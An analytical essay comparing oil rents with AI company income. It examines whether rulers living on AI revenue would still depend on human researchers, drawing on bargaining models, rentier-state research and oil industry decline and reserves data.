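# Do AI profits depend on constant innovation in a way that oil income does not?

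## The comparison between oil wells and AI companies

A government can live on oil income for decades while most of its people take no part in producing the oil. In recent years, some writers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could provide the same kind of income, and that rulers who lived on it would lose their reasons to care about their people's schooling, health and rights. The main reason to doubt this is that AI companies have so far kept their income by releasing better models, and skilled people have done most of the research needed to make them.

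### Rent and the rentier state

Economists call income a rent when it exceeds what is needed to keep the people, capital or land that produce it in use. Suppose a barrel of oil costs 20 dollars to produce, including wages and a normal return to investors, and sells for 70. The other 50 dollars are rent, since the well would keep running without them. Makers of ordinary goods rarely keep such a margin. The World Bank explains, in a passage reproduced by Our World in Data (2026), that competitors expand the supply of a produced good until the excess profit is gone, while a natural resource in fixed supply often sells far above its cost. The World Bank also warns that rent from oil and minerals comes partly from running down a stock, so a country that spends it without building new capital is in effect borrowing against its future.

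A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents, such as oil income, rather than from taxing its people's work. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the theory to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who was writing about rents that foreigners pay directly to the state. The essay was mostly about Iran's industrial development, but at the end Mahdavy observed that a government that can grow without taxing its citizens becomes independent of them and has money left over to buy off pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers shortened this to "no representation without taxation".

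The International Monetary Fund's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), a review of the country's finances, puts government revenue in 2025 at 77.6 percent of GDP, of which oil supplied 70.9 points. The oil figure includes the estimated earnings of the state's investment fund, which held assets worth about 640 percent of GDP. The state owns most productive assets and employs nearly all Kuwaitis. IMF staff were still urging it to introduce a 5 percent value-added tax and to extend its company tax to all domestic firms.

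Oil rulers can still lose their income to war, falling prices or geology. The World Bank's *Kuwait*, a country note from April 2026, reports that conflict in the Middle East had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and completely halted the country's oil exports. The contrast with AI concerns only the risk of losing income for lack of new ideas.

Scholars dispute the resource curse, the claim that resource wealth tends to make states less democratic or less prosperous. In 2001, Michael Ross published a study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 that linked reliance on oil exports to lower democracy scores, and most published work since then supports that link. But Smith and Waldner also find credible studies that report no effect, an effect only under certain conditions, or even a benefit, and they argue from their own research that any political curse is overwhelmingly concentrated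 in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. If they are right, people who expect AI income to free rulers from depending on their people have a much narrower precedent than they usually assume.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the idea to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series from 2025. They argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and affect who holds power, through votes or credible threats. A government that depends on a varied economy therefore has reason to pay for schools and universities, run honest courts and protect the flow of information. If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, revenue would come from the machines and their owners, schooling would bring the state no return, and the state would stop paying for it. They call this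 loss of the incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse.

Drago and Laine expect a curse from AI to be stronger than the resource curse, for two reasons. First, AI will keep improving. An oil ruler still needs people to manage the income, staff the ministries and serve in the army, but AI and robots could eventually do all of that. Second, AI can't run out as oil can. Oil states have a long-term motive to diversify, which Drago and Laine see in Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 programme and in the kingdom's attempts to reform its treatment of women. The owners of advanced AI would have no such motive.

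The claim that AI will keep improving leaves open who will improve it. If skilled people do, then the income still depends on at least some people, whereas oil does not have to be improved to keep selling. The claim that AI cannot run out also needs qualifying. Using a model does not wear it out, but the income a ruler depends on can disappear quickly if a rival destroys the model's price by selling something better. Drago and Laine expect money to keep flowing into model-building, since they write that a state's returns will come from making sure that AI companies can build better models, but they doubt that this money will pay for people.

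Leverage is the ability to win concessions because the other side would lose something if you left or stopped work. Their own example is Silicon Valley, where they say firms offer large salaries, stock options, free meals and even laundry because they badly need engineers whom competitors would gladly hire. They concede in a footnote that this was true "at least" until AI's recent gains in programming.

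Drago and Laine also don't claim that every rentier ruler neglects the population. They quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each took in slightly more than 8,000 dollars of resource rent per person between 1995 and 2014. Each had lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute welfare spending in oil autocracies largely to credible threats of revolt, but Drago and Laine answer that AI surveillance and autonomous drones could remove such threats. They put more hope in the example of Norway, which was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. So even in their account, the source of income is one of several influences on rulers, who may still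 fear an uprising or lose an election even if they need nobody's work.

Readers of *The Intelligence Curse* have challenged its claims about oil. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader rejected the standard account of the resource curse and objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for comparing them to prove anything. The reply cited the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued in 1997 that the way a state gets its revenue shapes its institutions, and a remark by Cooper (2002) that oil "requires little labor", much of it foreign. Both are respectable sources for the mechanism, but they do not settle the reader's complaint, which was about how often it decides the outcome.

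Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison in *Gradual Disempowerment*, as part of a wider argument that economies, cultures and states serve human interests largely because they need human participation to function. States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and this need helped to bring about public education and wider political rights. The paper cites rentier states as an existing example of what happens when this need weakens. Without taxes, citizens engage less in politics, and the state uses its money to keep elites and the military loyal. The paper argues that ordinary competition between firms and between states would be enough to cause this with AI, without anyone plotting it.

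In their passage on taxes, Kulveit and colleagues write that governments now have to nurture innovation and high-skill work to support themselves, and that this would change if AI systems came to perform a large part of labour and innovation. The conclusion would be much weaker if AI took over labour but not innovation, because the state would still need the people who innovate. They do not estimate when, or whether, AI will take over both. Their argument also rests on more than revenue. AI could replace police and soldiers who might refuse an order, and a state that hands out AI wealth to citizens who no longer earn would gain economic leverage over them. A ruler who still needed researchers could use AI in both of these ways.

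### The objection from research

The objection to both arguments is that AI is a produced good. An oil field owner's rivals cannot make another field, but an AI company's rivals can build a better or cheaper model, and competition then erodes the excess profit as it does for other produced goods. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* about the limits of their own comparison between oil and AI. They write that oil production is tied to the place where the oil lies, while AI's promoters present it as something that any country can grow. On this view, an AI company must keep doing research to stay profitable. Research requires talented people, who come out of good schools and work best where they can speak, publish and travel. A ruler who lived on AI income would have to maintain these conditions, and would end up resembling the ruler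 of a varied economy more than the ruler of Kuwait.

The argument runs together five claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

1. Oil income needs little new knowledge. The records of the oil industry bear on this. They contain the natural decline of oil fields (the yearly fall in output when no new money goes in), the cost of holding output up, and the source of the skill that does it.
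2. AI income fades without research. Company accounts and prices are the evidence here, above all how fast a model loses its earning power once it is no longer a frontier model, that is, one of the most capable available, and once competitors offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
3. The research needs scarce humans. Data on the AI workforce can test this, through the number of people who do the work, what employers pay for them, and how far compute (the processing power used to train and run models and to test ideas) can stand in for them.
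4. Needing these people gives them leverage over rulers, and ordinary citizens share in it. Formal models of bargaining set out when this should happen. The record of what AI staff have won from their employers, together with history and statistics on scientists under autocratic rule, can tell us whether it does.
5. AI will not soon replace them. Growth models, measurements of research automation (AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers) and forecasts all bear on this.

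The objection fails if any step in its reasoning from AI income to public freedom is wrong. If a model went on earning for twenty years without further research, its owner could dismiss the researchers. If capable researchers were plentiful, the owner could replace anyone who made demands. Even if they were scarce, a ruler might give them villas, foreign schools for their children and freedom to read what they like, and give the rest of the population nothing. And if AI learned to do the research itself, it would keep the income going without scarce human researchers. That is close to what Drago and Laine have in mind, and such a system would be a better asset than an oil field, which eventually runs dry.

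Showing that oil production takes a great deal of expertise would narrow the gap between oil and AI. But it would also undermine the claim about leverage, because oil rulers would then have depended on experts all along, and many of them have conceded little to their own citizens.

Timing also matters because a child who starts school this year will need about two decades to become a researcher. A ruler who expects AI to take over research within five years will expect little revenue from that child's education, even if every AI company in the country is short of staff today. Kulveit and colleagues describe this effect for work in general, noting that firms and individuals stop investing in human skills once they expect automation, before it is complete. So expecting AI to do the research soon could weaken the case for schools even if the expectation turned out to be wrong.

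### What a company needs and what a ruler needs

A company can depend on its researchers far more than the country's ruler does, but much of the argument treats the two kinds of dependence as the same. Suppose a team of researchers leaves a company, which then loses 100 million dollars in yearly profit. With a 20 percent tax on profits, the treasury loses 20 million. If the team joins a competitor in the same country and earns as much for its new employer, the treasury loses nothing. Competition between employers gives researchers leverage over companies, but within one country it gives them almost none over the government. To put pressure on a ruler, they would have to leave the country or stop working. The economist Albert Hirschman described two choices open to dissatisfied people, exit (leaving an organisation or country) and voice (protesting within it), and a ruler can restrict both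 in ways that a company cannot.

The ruler's stake depends on how much of the state's income comes from AI. Drago and Laine expect states to live on taxes from AI companies and from the firms that use AI, and they propose using the sources of state revenue as a warning sign. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes on all companies made up 11.5 percent of the average state's revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. As AI's share rose towards those levels, a ruler would have more to lose if many researchers left, and more reason to forbid them to leave.

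Besides taxing an AI company, a ruler might own it outright, give it orders, or buy shares in AI companies abroad through an investment fund like Kuwait's and leave the hiring of researchers to someone else. Oil offers a precedent for leaving the expertise to others. Yew and colleagues recount that in the twentieth century, foreign oil companies signed concession agreements that gave them exclusive rights to land in oil-producing territories. Rulers relied on these companies, which in turn relied on engineers. Cooper, in the passage quoted in the discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, describes the result as a "spigot economy", in which a few global firms are able to extract the oil and whoever controls the tap collects the rent.

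An AI company, however, can move its models and much of its staff to another country if the government lets it, whereas an oil company cannot move an oil field. That gives the AI company some leverage of its own. A ruler anxious to keep it might offer low taxes, cheap electricity and light regulation, none of which improves public services such as village schools.

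## Models of when rulers must bargain with those who produce their income

A company that can move abroad has some leverage over a government, and a researcher who can emigrate might too. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) worked out when such leverage makes a government give something up. They turned Hirschman's ideas about leaving and protesting into a game between a government and a citizen. The citizen can also represent a group whose members have already organised.

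### The exit, voice and loyalty game

Before the game begins, the government has taken something from the citizen, perhaps by raising a tax or withdrawing a civil right. Clark and colleagues set the value of what was taken at 1 for both players and measure every other value on the same scale. The citizen then has three options.

- Exit: the citizen leaves and gets E, the value of the best alternative. The government keeps the 1 it took.
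- Loyalty: the citizen stays and accepts the loss, for a payoff of 0. The government gets 1 + L, where L is what a loyal citizen is worth to it.
- Voice: the citizen protests, at a cost of c, and the government must respond. If it gives back what it took, the citizen ends with 1 − c and the government with L. If it refuses, the citizen chooses again, between leaving (E − c for the citizen, 1 for the government) and staying (−c for the citizen, 1 + L for the government).

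Clark and colleagues count emigration as exit, along with moving money out of reach of a tax, working less, or sending a child to a private school. L covers votes and other political support as well as future investment and taxes.

The solution starts from the last move, when a citizen whose protest has failed chooses whether to leave. The citizen has lost c either way, so they leave only if E is above 0. If E is not above 0, the government gets 1 + L by refusing and only L by giving way, so it refuses. If E is above 0, refusing drives the citizen out and leaves the government with 1, while giving way leaves it with L, so it gives way only if L is above 1. Clark and colleagues call a government dependent on the citizen if L is above 1, and autonomous otherwise. Even when the government is dependent, the citizen protests only if winning is worth at least as much as leaving, that is, if E is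 no higher than 1 − c.

The table applies these rules to four cases, with numbers chosen for illustration.

| Case | E | c | L | Outcome | Citizen gets | Ruler gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile researcher | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | Protests, and the ruler gives way | 0.8 | 5 |
| Ordinary citizen whom the ruler does not need | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Leaves | 0.5 | 1 |
| The same researcher under an exit ban | −0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | Stays and keeps quiet | 0 | 6 |
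| The same researcher after AI has taken over the work | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Leaves | 0.5 | 1 |

If the ruler refused the mobile researcher's demand, the researcher would leave, for a payoff of 0.3, rather than stay, for −0.2. The ruler expects this and gives in, because the ruler gets 5 by giving in and only 1 if the researcher leaves. The researcher therefore gets 0.8 by protesting, compared with 0.5 by leaving at once.

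The ordinary citizen has the same offer abroad but cannot use it to win anything from the ruler, because the ruler would end up with 0.5 by giving way and 1 by letting the citizen go. Many people have no offer abroad. If this citizen's E were −0.5, the citizen would stay and accept the loss, and the ruler would end up with 1.5.

An exit ban makes trying to leave worse for the researcher than accepting the loss. The ruler needs the researcher as much as before, but now gets 6 by refusing and 5 by giving way, so a protest would only leave the researcher 0.2 worse off. Soviet physicists worked under such restrictions, and China limits the travel of some of its AI staff. But a ban secures the full value of 5 only if the researcher keeps working well. Working less is also a form of exit, and a manager may find it hard to tell a researcher who is stuck from one who has stopped trying. If withholding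 effort is a tolerable option, E is above 0 again and the researcher regains some leverage.

Once AI has taken over the work, the researcher is in the same position as the ordinary citizen, despite having the same skills and passport as before. The loss of leverage is abrupt. A fall in L from 5 to 1.1 does not change the outcome, but a further fall to 0.9 makes the ruler unwilling to give way. The ruler would still like to keep the researcher, but not enough to give up something worth 1. A smaller request might still succeed. If the thing at stake were worth only 0.25, a ruler with an L of 0.5 would return it to someone with a modest offer elsewhere. Partial automation could therefore limit researchers to smaller requests long before it leaves them with no leverage.

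Repression can also backfire on a ruler who needs mobile people. Suppose the police make protest so dangerous that c rises to 0.6. Winning would then be worth only 0.4 to the mobile researcher, while leaving is worth 0.5. The researcher therefore leaves without protesting, and the ruler gets 1 instead of 5.

### Concessions without protest

In an extended version of the game, Clark and colleagues let the government first decide whether to take something from the citizen. An autonomous government always does, but a dependent government takes nothing if it knows that the citizen could credibly leave, because it would have to either give back what it took or lose the citizen. Powerful people may therefore never need to protest, so researchers who make no demands could be either helpless or already content with what they have.

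A ruler can also depend on citizens who stay silent. East Germany's government relied on its citizens to keep the economy going, but after it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, it could ignore them. In May 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out, and they began to protest in large numbers. Clark and colleagues read the government's eventual surrender as proof that it had depended on its citizens all along. A ruler who can't tell which researchers have offers abroad may also make concessions to some who have none.

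The game also has a version with taxes that repeats over time. A government that raises its tax rate collects the higher rate for one period, after which mobile taxpayers withdraw their assets. Whether it does so depends on δ, the weight it gives to next year's revenue compared with this year's. It keeps the low rate if

δ ≥ 1 − (low rate ÷ high rate).

With rates of 20 and 50 percent, the ruler keeps the low rate only if δ is at least 0.6, so a patient ruler with a δ of 0.9 would keep it. If each year also brings a 40 percent chance that AI will take over the taxpayers' work, next year's revenue from them is weighted by only 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. This is below the threshold, so the same ruler raises the tax. As with spending on schools, the ruler's choice can change just because automation is expected.

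Researchers who expect AI to replace them have reason not to trust a ruler's promises. Clark and colleagues observe that people may withdraw their investment if they expect a government to become less dependent on them, and that rulers sometimes set up democratic institutions to make their promises believable. The researchers might therefore press for lasting guarantees while the ruler still needs them. But the ruler would have to accept decades of constitutional limits in return for only a few more years of their work. The sooner the ruler expects automation, the less likely such a bargain becomes.

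### Income that needs few citizens

*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) examines how the source of a ruler's income affects what the ruler provides to the public. In the model, a ruler stays in office by satisfying a winning coalition, the people whose support is essential. This may be a few officers in a military government, and it is about half of the voters in a country that elects its president directly. A ruler can reward a few officers with money and contracts, but rewarding millions of people this way costs too much, so a ruler with a large coalition provides public goods, which benefit everyone.

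The ruler's spending has to fit within a budget:

R + N·r·f(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

The left side is the ruler's income, which comes from free resources and taxes. R stands for "free resources" such as oil rents and foreign aid, which come in whether or not citizens work. Tax revenue comes from N residents at a rate r. Their output, f(g), rises with public goods, g, because healthy, informed and mobile people produce more. The right side is the ruler's spending on public goods at a price p and on private rewards z for each of the W members of the coalition.

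Some public goods, such as a free press, the right to assemble and open information about the government, help people do business with each other but also help them organise a revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call these coordination goods. Suppose two rulers each have an income of 100 and respond to unrest by closing newspapers and banning meetings, which cuts their country's taxable output by a fifth. A ruler who gets 90 from taxes and 10 from oil loses 18, while one who gets 90 from oil and 10 from taxes loses 2. The second ruler can afford to silence people and use the oil money to compensate the coalition.

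To test this, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith built an index of coordination goods from civil liberties, the number of radios, the number of general strikes, and whether the government reported its tax revenue. The data covered 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Among governments with the smallest coalitions that faced growing unrest, additional oil or aid income worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with an index about a fifth of a standard deviation lower five years later. Governments with large coalitions showed no significant effect. This fits the theory, but the evidence that oil's effect depends on unrest is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The estimated effect of oil was at least as large in countries where unrest was falling, although the theory predicts little change there. The researchers also call their measure of revolutionary threat primitive.

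In a companion paper, *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated how such income affects a ruler's risk of losing office. For leaders with small coalitions, an extra 10 percent of GDP in non-tax revenue roughly halved that risk. The same amount of oil revenue cut it by about 20 percent, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once they included foreign aid.

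Income from an AI system that needed no further research would belong in R. If the system needs researchers, some of its income belongs in the tax term and depends on g. In this model g is the same for everybody, but a ruler may be able to provide it only to the researchers. An uncensored internet connection and a good library in the laboratory would give them much of what a free press would, while the ruler continued to censor everyone else. In the model's budget, the researchers' freedom would then be a private reward.

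Even where research needs public goods, it may not need the ones that rulers fear. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that public health raises output without doing much to help people organise. The same might be true of mathematics teaching and fast trains, so a ruler could pay for all three and still close newspapers.

### The price of an educated minority

Educated people can cause trouble for an autocrat even when they do not strike or emigrate, because they understand how the country is governed and can tell others. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman 2019) argues that many recent autocrats survive by persuading the public that they are competent, and rely much less on terror than their predecessors did. In its data on leaders of non-democracies who lasted at least five years, 62 percent of those who took office in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year, compared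 with 28 percent of those who took office in the 2000s. Guriev and Treisman attribute much of this decline to the spread of higher education, which makes crude repression less effective, though they also mention the human rights movement, new technology and the end of the Cold War.

In the model in Guriev and Treisman's *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020), citizens cannot directly observe whether the ruler is competent. They judge by their living standards, state propaganda, and what an informed elite tells them through independent media, and they overthrow a ruler they judge incompetent. The ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying off the elite, or police to put down a revolt. An earlier version of the model, in Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive*, treats buying off the elite and censoring the media as substitutes, so a ruler who has paid off critics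 has less need to censor them.

In *Spin Dictators*, a summary of a later book with Treisman, Guriev explains that rulers who want a modern economy need an educated, creative class for growth, but must pay or silence its members who see through the regime. This costs more as the class grows. If the ruler does not let it grow, the economy stagnates and the ruler loses popularity. Guriev expects modernisation to make this form of rule unsustainable eventually, but he does not expect democracy to replace it in every case. In Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro went back to open repression, with disastrous results for the economy.

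Because the dilemma comes from the size of the educated class, it gives only limited support to the view that AI income will keep rulers dependent on educated people. Suppose that keeping one graduate quiet costs 50,000 dollars a year. A ruler whose economy needs 5 million graduates would pay 250 billion dollars a year. If the economy instead needed 5,000 AI researchers and little other skilled work, the ruler would pay 250 million, a small sum compared with large AI revenues.

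The other graduates would keep their education for the rest of their lives, and losing their jobs would give them a new grievance. For a few decades the ruler might have to pay or silence millions of people who no longer contributed much to the economy. But Guriev and Treisman point out that new technology has already made it easier for governments to identify troublemakers before they act. If AI made surveillance much cheaper, a large educated class would be less of a burden to the ruler and less protected.

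### Fear of revolt as a reason for schools

Rulers have also built schools for people whose work they did not need. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) try to explain why Oman's people fared so much better than Equatorial Guinea's. They use British diplomatic records to trace how the threat of revolution changed decisions in Oman.

Sultan Said, who ruled Oman when oil production began in the 1960s, refused to spend much on his people. In the 1968 budget, 75 percent went to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He thought schools produced rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". By then an uprising in the southern region of Dhofar had become a Marxist movement that wanted to take over the whole country. After a second group attacked the armed forces in the north in 1970, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed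 him with British support.

Qaboos and his British backers believed that development would prevent a revolution. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil money paid for both the schooling and a stronger army. By 1976 the government had defeated the rebels in Dhofar.

Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern in other countries. They used countries without a serious movement against the regime to estimate how schooling and health would have developed in countries that had one. In oil-rich states where a movement sought to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than they estimated it would have been without the movement. Neither similar movements in countries with little or no oil nor separatist movements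 in oil-rich states made much difference to secondary enrolment. The result for oil-rich states rests on nine countries and seems to hold only for left-wing movements, which are the most likely to demand redistribution. It is still good evidence that rulers can have a reason to educate people without needing their labour.

This can be reconciled with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's finding that oil-rich autocrats under threat restrict public goods, because the two studies measured different things. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's index consists mostly of freedoms and access to information, while Eibl and Hertog looked at schools and health care. A threatened oil ruler could well expand schools and health care while restricting freedoms and information. Eibl and Hertog also report that physical repression increased after such movements appeared, and they argue that oil rulers prefer welfare to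 political reform because welfare leaves them in control.

In the exit, voice and loyalty game, L was high in Oman under Qaboos for political reasons. He needed people's acquiescence to survive, and those who joined the rebels were withdrawing it. If L can come from fear as well as from income, AI could take over all the research without reducing L to zero for the population as a whole. Drago and Laine's argument therefore depends on their answer that surveillance and autonomous weapons would remove the fear. Oman's history also suggests that new schools in an AI-rich autocracy would be weak evidence that its ruler needs researchers, since the ruler may have built them out of fear. Nor does fear always lead rulers to build schools, since Sultan Said responded to the same rebels by keeping the schools closed.

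### From a few thousand researchers to everyone else

Even if a ruler depends on AI researchers who can leave, nothing in the game gives other citizens the same leverage. Clark and colleagues define dependence separately for each group, and give the example of Mexico between 1876 and 1929. Its governments listened to the industries that used sophisticated technology, whose skilled people could go elsewhere, and preyed on the rest of the population.

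They use the same reasoning to explain why rich countries tend to be democratic. As an economy develops, more people have skills and assets they can take elsewhere, so a government that needs them has to please a growing share of the population. On this account, the number of people with leverage matters more than how much each of them has. If AI did most skilled work and a small research staff kept it competitive, the government would have to please a smaller share of the population, even if each researcher were very powerful.

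A ruler can meet researchers' demands for higher pay without changing anything for other people. If 5,000 researchers' work is worth $5 billion a year to the ruler, and a raise of $200,000 each costs $1 billion, the ruler agrees. If they ask for a free press, and the ruler considers the added risk of losing office as bad as losing $20 billion a year, the ruler refuses, even if all of them then leave. The game omits this difference because it gives the disputed benefit the same value for both sides. Some researchers might hold out for the free press anyway, but the ruler can make separate offers to their colleagues, and each person who accepts weakens the bargaining position of the rest.

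The ruler could also hire researchers from abroad. They could credibly threaten to go home, so they would probably live well. But they would have little reason to bargain for political rights in a country they may leave in five years, and the ruler would not need local schools to replace them. This works only while some other country educates more researchers than it employs, so not every ruler could do it.

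A third possibility is separate schooling, and the talent-pool argument is mainly an argument against it. Suppose that one child in 10,000 could become an outstanding AI researcher, so a country with 10 million children has 1,000 potential researchers. If talent is evenly spread and the ruler educates only the children of the richest 5 percent, the country finds 50 of them. A ruler who needs researchers has a strong reason to look for them in poor families too.

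A ruler can search the whole population for talent without educating everyone to the same level. The state could give all children basic schooling, test them at age 12, and send the best 1 percent to special schools. If the test were good, those 100,000 children would include most of the future researchers. Defenders of the talent-pool argument can answer that no test at 12 is that good, that people develop late, and that researchers need capable teachers, engineers and technicians, who must also be found and trained. The more these objections hold, the closer the ruler comes to needing ordinary mass education.

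The case for open discussion is harder to make. Researchers have to be able to criticise each other's results and learn about work done elsewhere, but that may require no more than freedom inside the laboratory and permission to attend conferences. Rulers would need to extend this freedom to the general public only if it were hard to confine to researchers. It could be hard to confine if people who have learned to avoid political subjects also become timid about scientific ones, or if the best researchers refuse to live where their families and friends can't speak freely. Both are plausible, but neither follows from any of these models.

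People who expect the need for research to protect the public must therefore assume both that researchers will stay scarce and able to leave, and that the ruler cannot provide the conditions they need without extending them to everyone else. If the ruler can restrict those conditions to researchers at some expense, the ruler will weigh that expense against the danger of a free and educated public.

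People who expect a privileged enclave of researchers in a neglected country must assume that narrow or foreign schooling will produce enough talent, that good research can continue in isolation from the rest of the country, and that the rest of the population can't frighten the ruler into sharing the money. Oman is evidence against the last assumption, at least with the means of repression available in 1970. Oil workers have sometimes stopped their country's main source of income by striking, which suggests that a small group can use its position for political ends.

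The models give a ruler different incentives for schooling and for political freedoms, though the two sides tend to treat them as going together. Wide schooling helps the ruler find talent and may calm the population, while a free press mainly helps the ruler's opponents. A ruler who needed researchers could therefore provide good schools for nearly everyone, pay scientists well and let them travel, and still control the newspapers.

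## Oil industry records: how much knowledge and skill oil income needs

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith count oil money among the free resources that reach a ruler whether or not citizens work. But someone still has to drill and maintain the wells, or output falls. The size of the difference between oil and AI depends on how fast output falls without that work, and on whether a ruler needs the country's own people to do it.

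### How fast output falls

Output from an oil field usually rises for some years, peaks, and then declines as pressure drops and water reaches the wells. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that monitors energy markets, analysed records from about 15,000 oil and gas fields for *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025). It found that conventional oil fields past their peak lose an average of 5.6 percent of their output each year. The very largest lose 2.7 percent and small ones more than 11 percent. The average is 1.8 percent in the Middle East and 9.7 percent in Europe, where many fields are offshore.

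Those fields would decline faster if their owners stopped spending money on them. The IEA estimates that without new investment, world oil output would fall by an average of 8 percent a year over the next decade. The Middle East and Russia would lose 45 percent of their output in ten years, or about 6 percent a year, and advanced economies would lose 65 percent. Nearly 90 percent of the money invested in finding and producing oil and gas since 2019 has only made up for decline. Argus Media's *Higher spending needed to maintain oil, gas output* (2025) puts this spending at about 500 billion dollars a year, compared with the 360 billion that would have been enough if fields still declined at the rates of the 1980s.

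Shale wells decline much faster. They draw on dense rock that producers have to crack open with high-pressure fluid, and each well soon drains the rock around it. The IEA expects that if investment in American-style shale oil and gas stopped, output would fall by more than 35 percent within a year and by another 15 percent the year after. Shale would lose about the same share of its output in two years as the Middle East and Russia would in ten.

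Even so, most of this spending goes toward repeating known methods. The IEA's examples of ways to slow decline in conventional fields are repairing wells, drilling new wells between existing ones, and pumping in water to push out the oil. All of this takes skilled engineers and crews. They can still get oil by doing roughly what they did last year, whereas an AI company that repeated last year's training run would only get a model equivalent to the one it already had.

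New fields take more inventiveness, but the benefits arrive late. Conventional projects have recently taken almost 20 years to go from exploration licence to first oil: five to find the field, eight to appraise and approve it, and six to build the equipment. If a ruler dismissed every exploration geologist today, oil income might not fall as a result until the 2040s.

### Cost and price

Production costs determine how much of a barrel's price is rent. In March 2026 the Dallas Fed (2026), a regional branch of the American central bank, asked companies in Texas and parts of two neighbouring states what oil price they needed. The average answer was 43 dollars a barrel to cover the running costs of existing wells and 66 dollars to drill a new well at a profit. For large companies, the averages were 32 and 59 dollars.

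Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, sold its crude for an average of 69.20 dollars a barrel in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. At that price, ignoring differences between grades of oil, the owner of the average new well in the Texas survey would have received about 3 dollars a barrel more than they needed. Aramco's production business took in 275.7 billion dollars and made an operating profit of 195.5 billion, which is about 42 dollars for each barrel of oil or the equivalent in gas. Part of that profit is a normal return on capital rather than rent, but it excludes the royalties Aramco pays to the Saudi state, which are also rent. ABC News' *Low energy prices sting Aramco profits and squeeze Saudi development plans* attributes Aramco's low costs to geology, since the oil lies close to the surface.

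Aramco invested 37.8 billion dollars in this business in 2025, about 14 percent of its revenue. If it had invested nothing and output had then fallen by 6 percent a year while prices stayed the same, revenue would have been 6 percent lower after one year and about 12 percent lower after two. For those two years, the company would have saved more than it lost. This is a rough calculation, and a real company would also lose staff and suppliers that it would later want back. But it suggests that a Gulf ruler could neglect the industry for several years before the treasury suffered, whereas a shale producer could not go that long without investing.

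From one year to the next, oil income depends far more on prices than on field decline. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose from 58.92 dollars a barrel in mid-December 2025 to 118.35 dollars at the end of March 2026, according to Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026). The main cause was war in the Gulf, which also kept Aramco from exporting freely. The company's average selling price of 108.10 dollars in the second quarter partly offset the effect of those limits, according to Argus Media.

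Other companies' inventions can also lower the price of oil. Conventional fields supplied 97 percent of the world's oil in 2000 and 77 percent in 2024, mainly because American companies had learned to produce oil from shale. The extra supply helped to bring down prices in 2014, and every oil exporter lost income because of an invention it had no part in. This is the closest the oil industry comes to a rival AI company releasing a better model, but a Gulf producer with very low costs could still sell at a large profit after the price had halved.

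### Reserves that knowledge created

Over several decades, oil income has depended a great deal on knowledge. A country's oil reserves are the amount that producers expect to extract at a profit from known fields with current methods, so reserves grow when methods improve. The economist Morris Adelman compared them to warehouse stock, which the owner keeps replacing as long as doing so is profitable. In *Sustainable Growth and Valuation of Mineral Reserves* (1994), he gives the example of the Kern River field in California, discovered in 1899. In 1942 its remaining reserves were estimated at 54 million barrels. Over the next 44 years it produced 736 million, and it still had 970 million left, because engineers had learned more about the field and had better ways to extract its oil.

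The Persian Gulf's reserves grew even more. In 1944, a mission of experts estimated that the region had 21 billion barrels of proved and probable reserves. By the end of 1993, it had produced 188 billion and still reported reserves of 663 billion, although Adelman warned that the later figure was more generous than American standards would allow. He thought that most of the oil probably still came from fields the 1944 mission had known about. He described the new reserves in old American fields as "a growth of knowledge, paid for by investment".

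Paul David and Gavin Wright made a broader version of this argument in *Increasing Returns and the Genesis of American Resource Abundance* (1997). Between 1870 and 1910, the United States became the world's leading producer of minerals, and most people put this down to lucky geology. David and Wright found that the country's share of production was far larger than its share of the minerals geologists now believe were in the ground. In 1910, geologists credited the United States with over a fifth of the world's known iron ore and 70 percent of the potential reserves. Its share of known ore had dropped to about 8 percent by the 1950s, mostly because people had explored other continents thoroughly.

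Americans had started looking for minerals earlier, with public money. David and Wright's *The Origins of American Resource Abundance* (1996), the working paper behind the article, reports that 29 of the 33 states had sponsored a geological survey by 1860. Columbia College opened a school of mines in 1864, and more than 20 American schools awarded mining degrees over the following decades. By 1893 the United States had more mining students than any European country except Germany.

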